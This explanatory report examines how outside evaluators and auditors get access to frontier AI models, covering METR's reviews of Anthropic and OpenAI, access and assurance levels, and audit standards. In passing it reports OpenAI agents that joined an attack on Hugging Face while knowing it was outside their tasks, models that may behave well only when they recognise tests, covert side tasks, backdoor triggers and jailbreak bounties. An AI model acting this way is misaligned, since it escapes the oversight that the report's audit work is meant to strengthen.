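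Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies questioned. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The questions also concern external evaluation, so the answers could give the AI Office its first occasion to decide what counts as adequate access.

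The Commission then asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. It was still assessing their replies on 6 December, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Written answers leave the Commission dependent on what the companies tell it. Civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders in an open letter to ensure that evaluations follow, and penalties if needed (described in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They argued that the most demanding duties rest on the developers' own declarations and that the EU must be able to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

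The Omnibus gave the AI Office similar powers over AI systems that companies build on their own models, with exceptions such as AI in regulated products. The office can order access, require companies to retain data and documents, and appoint outside experts and auditors. For a system that is also a very large search engine, as ChatGPT is, the Omnibus describes the DSA's risk assessment and audit as the "first point of entry". The AI Office may therefore begin with an audit by a firm that OpenAI has chosen and paid, though it can still conduct its own investigation.

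## What outside evaluators of frontier models have been allowed to see

Although the Commission can now legally demand access to frontier models, outside evaluators have so far mostly worked on terms they negotiated with the developers. METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents, usually states in its reports what it saw, how long it had and what the company could cut from the text.

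### What each kind of access reveals

An evaluator who can only query a model can show that the model does something its developer says it won't. If she finds this before release, the developer can still fix the failed safeguard. But queries can't show that a model will never misbehave, because no set of questions covers everything users might ask. Charnock and colleagues add that results depend on which techniques the evaluator uses to draw out the model's abilities.

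An evaluator given a "helpful-only" version of a model, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests, is less likely to mistake a refusal for an inability to answer. That mistake would be serious if users later found a way around the refusals.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the raw text can show why a model did something. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been taking a hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway. An investigator who saw only their actions might have concluded that they had misunderstood the instructions. A reasoning trace does not record everything a model computes, so a trace that looks harmless proves little.

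Developers can also let an evaluator see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it and may conclude that it never occurs. The probabilities let her calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

Fine-tuning means training the model further, here on examples the evaluator chooses. A developer may have taught a model to avoid a subject without removing what it knows, and a little more training can get it to use that knowledge again. Fine-tuning therefore helps an evaluator avoid underestimating the most a model can do. It matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves.

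Access to a model's weights and activations (the signals inside the network as it runs) helps evaluators find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. For example, someone might have tampered with the training data so that the model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. An evaluator limited to queries would have to guess the phrase. Being able to search the model's internals makes her less likely to pass a sabotaged model as clean.

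With access to internal documents, evaluators can find mistakes that no test of the model could reveal. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026), which had also received non-public material, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative in its summary of the survey.

Interviewing a developer's employees can help outside evaluators judge how much weight to give a reported figure. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees believed Claude Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that five of them had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them but could not tell how much. An outside interviewer could ask the five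 why they changed their answers, and so avoid treating the result as unanimous.

### The case against query-only audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) criticized outside audits of leading models for relying mainly on queries. It argued that auditors also need white-box access so that they can attack the model more effectively, study how it reaches its answers and fine-tune it. It also called for access to documents, data and internal test results, which would help auditors examine how the company built the model and target their tests better. It listed technical, physical and legal safeguards in response to concerns that this access would endanger secrets.

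Developers have since expanded access to documents more than white-box access. By 2026 some evaluators were reading internal reports and questioning staff. But Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights anyone can download. The methods would probably work on closed models too, but nobody outside the companies had shown how much more evaluators would find by using them.

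Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels:

| Level | The model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, with raw reasoning, a helpful-only version, versions from earlier in training and the option to switch off safety filters | System prompt, outline of training topics, description of safeguards, statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
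| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities, filter responses and control over how the model picks its words | Also detailed test methods and settings of the deployed system | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients (how small changes inside the model would alter its output) and direct access to the filters | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

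They consider AL1 suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the evaluation. They think developers could offer AL2 today, because they expect it to add little security risk and believe existing technical and legal safeguards could probably handle that risk. Some developers have already let outsiders fine-tune models or see word probabilities, but have given them little time. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, and no company appears to have given anyone more than 20 business days. These findings are based on public information, so the companies' actual practice may differ.

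More access should reduce both false negatives, where an evaluator misses a dangerous ability, and false positives, where she overstates one. Much of the debate concerns false negatives, but METR's review of the sabotage report contains an example of a false positive. Anthropic had published a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task unnoticed. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had flaws and that the model's true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less concerned about the model but slightly more suspicious of the report's other experiments.

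Access also creates a risk of leaks. Researchers have shown that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Notes on how to get past a safety filter would help criminals if an evaluator stored them carelessly. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think a leak is unlikely and that precautions from other industries would probably contain the risk, but they had no experience to draw on for white-box access to closed models.

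### Ten days before a release

METR's tests of new Claude models are too short to meet AL1. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to it for 10 business days, half the time that the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. METR, which worked unpaid, ran five tasks to judge how far the model could speed up AI research. It then drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR said it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic complied with its own risk thresholds, or whether the model had any particular alignment properties.

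METR (2026) had the same 10 days to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 and could read the model's reasoning. It based its conclusions mainly on what Anthropic supplied (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee) and used its own tests only to complement this material. Charnock and colleagues suggest this approach for companies that can't offer evaluators more time but can offer more information. An evaluator can then say more in 10 days, but has to rely on figures it had no time to reproduce.

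### A review of Anthropic's own risk report

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models are safe. For the first review, in 2025, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. In 2026, it reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, which considers the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe.

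Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft on 11 February, and METR sent comments two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report, and on 4 March METR submitted two reviews for clearance, one of the original and one of the revision. The revision resolved two objections METR considered significant and six minor ones.

The team read the whole report, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. It also read a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, asked more than two dozen questions, and drew on tests of the model that METR had run for other purposes.

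METR also assessed the five redactions. Anthropic had said that four protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR found that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. Without such a check, readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing to the company.

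Anthropic could redact the review under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. It could also veto publication because the process was still a pilot, but METR wants to remove this right from future agreements. METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted. In the end it reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how Anthropic had changed its training.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found several of the supporting arguments weak. It could not tell how much the model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that they were tests. It also saw little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. It would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Evaluators don't have such evidence before a release.

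Anthropic's private answers led METR to drop some objections and soften others. METR downgraded one objection from significant to minor after Anthropic told it more about a scan for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic said that staff had done a basic check of those, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty. METR tried to mark where it relied on such answers, but readers can't see them, and METR mostly had to trust that they were accurate.

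### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders saw much rawer evidence in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August 2026. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited them back after they questioned how it had compiled the data, and again after they reported that the data was incomplete.

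The evaluators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning. They didn't have time to read everything, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the omitted passages and marked them as paraphrases. METR stated that, apart from the redactions described in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

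The agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation. As Redwood Research explains, it excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's account before publication and did not try to confirm it. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot show whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

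The Decoder reports that METR called for later investigations to go further, with independent researchers tracing such behaviour back to the training that produced it and checking whether the developer's remedies would work. The researchers would have to run every model involved, reconstruct the incident from complete transcripts and interview staff. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

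### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR came closer to that depth of access in a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR again took no payment, but it used free tokens (credit for running the models), mostly to analyse data.

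METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving considerably faster than before, though it was very uncertain how much faster. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...".

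METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, which is much better than undisclosed redactions. But METR concedes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, and nobody outside the two organisations can check, which comes close to what Buck calls "evidence-laundering".

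Anthropic had a serious reason for the cuts. If the evidence showed how to speed up AI research, publishing it could help competitors do the same and add to the risk METR was studying. A second outside evaluator or a regulator could read the full text in confidence without creating that problem.

Reviewers of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but cut nothing. For the section on automated research, METR could also use the extensive non-public data from its eleven-week study. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)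 agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Independence without a fee

Unlike the auditors of online platforms and company accounts, METR has taken no funding from the industry it examines. It is funded mainly by donations, along with a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, the developers give METR large amounts of free tokens, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

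For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. The companies could redact their own secrets but had no right to approve the report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR still needs the companies' goodwill, because they decide whether to give it access again, and the report is unusually open about the effects of this dependence.

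The companies could also leave the study without public notice before they approved the release of their non-public information, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and withdrawn. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting them. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment.

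METR had a similar concern at OpenAI, fearing that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions in both reports. Its candour is a point in its favour, but donations solve only part of the "client pays" problem because METR's arrangements, unlike the Gujarat scheme, still let the developer choose its examiner.

### The developers' case for limits

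The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can confirm a developer's own tests, try different methods, or add expertise the developer lacks, for instance on classified subjects. It says developers involve assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which leaves the company to decide when assessors are involved and how deeply.

The Forum gives several reasons for caution. Few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely, and their results are hard to compare without technical standards. Repeating all of a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and may be impossible if the methods would reveal trade secrets or depend on infrastructure that the company can't safely share. Detailed documents about safeguards could also help someone defeat them.

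Charnock and colleagues accept that giving evaluators access makes work for developers' staff, who have to set up accounts, supervise visitors and answer questions, often just before a release. They suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation, as companies in other industries do, and follow emerging standards to spend less time negotiating terms.

Parts of the Forum's report support deeper access. According to the report, repeating a test often reveals errors in how the developer ran or scored it, and documents describe how a safeguard is supposed to work, which may differ from how it performs under stress. Both points suggest that an assessor who sees only a written report will miss problems.

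Developers have also voluntarily shared sensitive details. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters, along with information on the filters' design and known weaknesses. Security concerns therefore don't rule out such access, though a company may reasonably share more with a government institute than with a small non-profit.

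### Access without handing over the secrets

A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and give the evaluator a controlled interface, which can include fine-tuning and even some white-box tools. The evaluator can run only the operations the developer has built into the interface and has to trust that it connects to the model the developer will release.

On-site work keeps the documents and data in the building. Other industries use review rooms, escorts and background checks for this purpose. The main burden on the auditor is staff time. METR, for example, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and its investigators at OpenAI had to make two extra visits before they had reasonably complete data.

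Secure enclaves, sealed-off parts of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, could reduce the need for trust. An evaluator could use one to run secret test questions on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. A developer could use a related method, the zero-knowledge proof, to prove a claim about a model or its training data without revealing either. Charnock and colleagues say such tools must become faster on large computations and less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

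Simpler precautions are available now, including non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file an evaluator opens. The logs protect the company, but the company can also use them to see what the evaluator is looking for.

METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer colleagues who can check the work.

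### Researchers without a contract

The public product's safeguards keep uninvited researchers from seeing what the model could otherwise do, and query limits may keep them from collecting enough answers for a reliable result. These researchers also take a legal risk, because searching for dangerous answers can breach the terms of service. The company may close their accounts, and in the United States it might sue them under computer-crime law or the copyright rules against bypassing technical protections.

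In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and others asked developers to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical one, it would not suspend their accounts for this work. Universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers, so that the company would not be the only judge of who qualifies. Several hundred people signed an open letter in support.

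Criminals can also claim to be doing research, and a company can't distinguish them from real researchers by their queries alone. Vetting by a university would address much of this problem, as would requiring researchers to report their findings to the company first. These safeguards would help less with biological weapons, where a detailed reply could do harm even if a well-meaning researcher obtained it.

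Developers have mostly set the terms of the legal protection they give outside researchers. Major AI companies promise not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, but these promises do not always cover research into a model's outputs or actions. Some companies pay for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could get past its ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards on ten test questions. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public would learn of a successful attack only if OpenAI agreed.

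American law gives outside researchers little protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer-crime statute, but companies can still sue. In 2024 the US Copyright Office advised against exempting AI safety research from the rules on bypassing technical protections. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. The EU's Code of Practice bans retaliation, but the Code binds only the companies that sign it.

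## The dispute over standards for AI auditors

So far, METR and the developers have negotiated the terms of each review separately. A law that requires audits of every large developer needs rules that any qualified auditor can follow. Illinois's 2026 law refers to such rules but does not contain them. From 2028, auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. They must also have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

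Frontier AI has no equivalent of the written rulebook that American accountants call "generally accepted auditing standards". NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, testified that Illinois's SB 315 therefore created "an impossible compliance burden", according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits*. The objection is partly right. Auditors can borrow from an international certification scheme, the accountants' rules for work outside company accounts, a proposed scale of assurance levels and government guidance on testing, but each covers only part of the job.

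### An early survey of AI auditors

Doubts about who may call their work an audit predate the debate about frontier models. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work, surveyed 152 people anonymously, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They found that audits were so poorly defined that outsiders could hardly check a company's claim to have been audited, and warned that such claims might make bias and harm worse.

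Of the auditors surveyed, 65% considered it important to analyse real-world harm and 41% to involve the people a system might harm directly, but they rarely did either.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards, disclosure of the main findings for peer review, and a formal way to evaluate auditors. They raised accreditation only as a possibility. A year later, New York began to enforce its hiring law with no formal evaluation or accreditation of auditors.

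### Certifying how a company manages AI

Companies can already have their AI management certified. ISO and IEC, which write voluntary international standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to govern its AI work. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists risk management, evaluation and monitoring among its subjects.

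A certification body, usually a private firm, audits the company against ISO/IEC 42001 and issues the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for these certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025).

National accreditors in turn check the certifiers. India's accreditor, NABCB, uses a form called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which covers both standards clause by clause. The certifier states where its procedures meet each requirement, and NABCB's assessors record whether they do.

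### The rules for certifiers

Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs a university-level education, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and one year of work with AI systems. Auditors must also have completed 24 hours of relevant training and have recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits. A team leader normally learns on audits run by someone who has conducted three audits under ISO/IEC 42001. During a transition period that ends in 2027, experience with the older information-security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, can replace the ISO/IEC 42001 experience.

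The team as a whole must understand the client's field, and the certifier decides what knowledge that requires. The certifier may bring in technical experts, but they can only advise the auditors. An auditor can therefore meet the individual requirements without having tested a language model for dangerous abilities.

The independence rules are stricter than New York's. A certifier may not advise the companies it certifies on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. Someone who has advised a client should normally stay off that client's audits for two years, and the person who decides on the certificate can't be one of the auditors. The certifier may hire individual auditors on contract but may not outsource the audit to another firm.

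The client still chooses and pays the certifier. It also agrees on the visit dates in advance, can object to particular auditors with good reason, and normally provides a guide for each auditor. These arrangements make visits run smoothly but give the client time to prepare, which the unannounced back-checks in Gujarat did not. Certifiers may also visit unannounced, for example to investigate a complaint.

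Before the audit, the certifier asks the client which material it can't show, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can audit adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit waits until the client grants access. The certifier therefore doesn't have to choose between assuming the worst about missing evidence and making a best guess, because a client that withholds essential evidence gets no certificate. But the certifier has a financial reason to decide that the audit can go ahead.

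ISO/IEC 42006 also has an annex on the length of audits, which the contents list published by ISO marks as binding. The length depends mainly on how many people work on AI at the company and on what the company does with it. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from an audit firm, gives figures in auditor-days, each equal to one auditor working for one day:

| People working on AI | Company that builds AI products from design to release | AI developer, provider or user | Company with several roles |
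|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Two auditors could complete five auditor-days in half a week, including the time to write the report. Certifiers must also consider complexity and risk, but they start from headcount, so a team of ten that trains a very capable model starts from the same five days as a team of ten that builds an invoice-sorting tool. METR had twice as many working days for Claude Opus 5.5 alone.

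Certifiers must keep a client's records for the current certification cycle, normally three years, and for one full cycle after it. The records include audit reports, complaints, decisions, the reasons for the time allowed for each audit, and evidence of the auditors' competence. The list does not expressly mention the notes and samples behind the findings, though auditors of company accounts must keep such material for seven years. Only the client receives the full report, but others can ask whether a company has a valid certificate and what it covers.

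### Why a certificate says little about a model

A certification audit has two stages. The auditors first read the documents that describe the management system, then check whether the company has put the system into practice and follows its own policies. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, which the certifier LRQA wrote for its customers, lists what auditors usually review, including business strategy, AI policy, key roles, communications plans and risk treatment. The company defines which activities the certificate covers, but the certifier must make sure that this scope includes all significant processes and risks.

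None of this requires the auditors to test a model. In the virology case, they could confirm that the developer had a procedure for choosing tests, a person responsible for it and a record of the result, but would have no reason to try the harder form of the test. ISO/IEC 42006 reflects this limit by requiring each certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services as certified. According to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1, such an audit is also not an audit of legal compliance.

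Certificates also change slowly. The certifier returns every year but re-examines the whole system only every three years. If a major model came out every 110 days, about ten would appear between full examinations.

Certification is still useful for questions about governance. An auditor in Illinois who has to assess a developer's internal controls could draw on a recent certification audit and spend more time on the models. Sam De Silva, a lawyer at CMS quoted by ICAEW, calls ISO/IEC 42006 the "essential companion" to ISO/IEC 42001 because it turns management principles into a rigorous, internationally recognised process. That description is fair for management systems.

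### The accountants' route

Accountants give opinions on matters other than company accounts, such as sustainability reports. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes auditing rules used in many countries, produced the standard ISAE 3000 for this work. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that AI auditors should adopt it instead of inventing their own rules on independence, evidence and reporting. His firm, BABL AI, sells audits of AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in which rules AI auditors adopt.

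ISAE 3000 distinguishes five roles. In an audit of the claim that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, the developer would be the responsible party because it owns the model. The measurer or evaluator, which may be the developer's own team or a specialist group, tests the model against the criteria. The engaging party, perhaps a regulator or the developer, commissions the audit. The practitioner gives the independent opinion, and the intended users, such as a hospital, rely on it.

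One organisation can hold several roles, but the practitioner must be independent of the responsible party. The practitioner may check someone else's measurements, which accountants call an attestation engagement, or make the measurements in a direct engagement. A review of the developer's own virology scores would be an attestation engagement. If the developer also commissions that review, it both supplies the evidence and pays for the opinion.

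The auditor must judge the subject against suitable criteria, meaning criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The system is fair" does not meet these requirements, but an auditor could assess a claim that a hiring tool selects each group at rates within a stated tolerance, as measured by a named method. The auditor may presume that criteria from a recognised body are suitable, but must judge the suitability of any written for a particular audit. Most criteria for AI are written this way, so the auditor has to defend the criteria as well as the measurement.

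An auditor's conclusion gives one of two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states an opinion in positive terms, such as "in our opinion, the developer ran the tests as described". With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and says only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the developer did otherwise.

Brown regards the EU's audits of online platforms as proof that the approach works, because the Commission modelled their method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. He concedes that the large accounting firms handled questions of procedure but largely lacked criteria for assessing how algorithms behave. This reading is generous, because missing criteria may explain why EY gave no assurance about how YouTube's algorithms worked, but not why firms withheld conclusions whenever the Commission was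 investigating. A standard that relies on professional judgement also allows auditors to be cautious mainly to protect themselves.

He identifies two other gaps. Accountants have not settled how many answers from a model make sufficient evidence, since a model may answer the same question differently when asked again, whereas accounts do not change between readings. People trained in assurance also often lack the technical skill to evaluate AI systems, and technical specialists often lack training in assurance.

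### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

Neither ISO/IEC 42006 nor ISAE 3000 specifies how deeply an auditor should examine a frontier AI developer. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to fill this gap. A level describes the auditor's confidence in their conclusion, so an audit can reach a high level even if it finds that the safeguards are poor.

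Each higher level rules out more findings that are accurate about one part of a company but misleading about the whole. For example, an auditor may examine the public chatbot but never see a riskier internal model. The results may go out of date when the company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still do harm as part of a system of agents. A company may also protect its public interface well but store its model weights carelessly.

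| Level | Duration | Access | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with its reasoning and word probabilities; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests, a document review and interviews with key staff | No glaring problem, but the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the internals of key systems; safety documents, decision records and samples of logs; staff from several teams | Repeats of some company tests and comparisons of policy with practice | Would reveal negligence and cherry-picked results, but assumes no active deception |
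| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, decision or relevant employee | Continuous monitoring and review of major decisions as they happen | Very likely correct, though sophisticated deception could escape |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also computing hardware and facilities, at short notice | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and several independent teams | Holds even against a well-funded effort to cheat |

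Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it adds evidence to the developer's self-assessment. They roughly estimate that it costs $300,000 to $600,000. They accept that it would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

AAL-2 is proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At this level, auditors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they have gathered themselves, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This might cost $1 million or more. Its proponents expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods.

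The paper describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. For AAL-3, the auditor needs automated monitoring of the developer's systems and a reliable account of its computing power, to detect a large undisclosed training run. Someone other than the developer must also pay the auditor. AAL-4 requires hardware that can prove what it has been used for, and could one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China. Either level could cost several million dollars a year. With significant investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though the paper calls both dates uncertain.

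METR's ten-day tests of new Claude models were shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit. Its eleven weeks at Anthropic came closer to AAL-2, but METR did not audit the company.

Brown's objection to reinventing assurance could apply to this scale, although he does not discuss it. Accountants already use "limited assurance" for a defined kind of conclusion, and readers may assume that AAL-1 means the same thing. An advantage of the scale is that it ties each label to a stated amount of access and time, whereas ISAE 3000 leaves both to the practitioner's judgement. Brundage and colleagues regard the levels as preliminary and in need of more precise definitions.

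### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its model weights are protected against theft. This is too vague to audit, because a defence that stops a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service. The developer therefore narrows the claim to say that no employee acting alone can copy the weights without authorisation.

At AAL-1, the auditor would read the security policy, interview the head of security and ask for written assurances. She would learn almost nothing about how the company stores its weights from querying the model. She could report that she saw no obvious gaps in the documented controls, but not whether staff follow them.

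At AAL-2, an auditor would compare the list of people with access against a sample of the access logs and read reports of earlier incidents. She would also bring in security testers to try to copy a file. If they failed, she could conclude that the controls worked in the systems she sampled, but she might still miss a copy of the weights in a customer's data centre.

At AAL-3, the auditor could locate every copy and, over several years, monitor the company for new copies and exceptions to the access rules. Her opinion would then cover the whole company, but it would still depend on the monitoring system. An attacker who had compromised that system or tampered with the chips could escape notice.

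At AAL-4, separate teams would test the monitoring, take apart sample chips to look for tampering and inspect data centres at short notice. Employees could earn a reward for reporting a theft. The conclusion would hold even if the developer were trying to deceive the auditors, unless it used a method the designers of the checks had not thought of.

### Government guidance on testing and disclosure

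Many audits will rely on tests of models, and governments have begun to agree on how to run some of these tests. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, issued *Best Practice*, its guidance for third-party evaluators. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

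The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. Evaluators should first write down why they are testing the model and exactly which ability they want to measure. They should then look for an existing test of that ability and check that its questions are neither too easy nor likely to have been in the model's training data. They should also compare a sample of the automated grades with human judgements.

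Evaluators should grade all models by the same rules but need not always give them the same prompts. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, using a prompt that suits one model may lead evaluators to underestimate another. Evaluators who change their prompts or grading rules during an evaluation should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

The guidance leaves out much of what an audit of a frontier developer would need. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps people with a task. It also does not explain how to design a new test or interpret the results. An auditor of the bioweapons claim could use it for the virology questions but not for the refusal tests or the trial with human participants. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI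 measurement* (2026), from AISI, the British member of the network, says the next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion paper published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to disclose at least the test's purpose and method, the model's exact version and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest.

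It also calls for almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval, a range that shows how far the score might vary with a different set of similar questions. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. An auditor could not use that result to confirm a claim that the model answers at least 80% of such questions correctly. With 830 correct answers out of 1,000, the interval would narrow to about 81% to 85%, and the auditor could confirm the claim.

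The paper favors openness by default but proposes that evaluators withhold hazardous data, methods for defeating safeguards, and some test questions that developers could otherwise train on. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more than the public, and developers might receive full details of the weaknesses in their own systems. The paper does not list protecting a developer's trade secrets as a reason for withholding information. The evaluator decides what to remove, whereas in METR's reviews the developer does.

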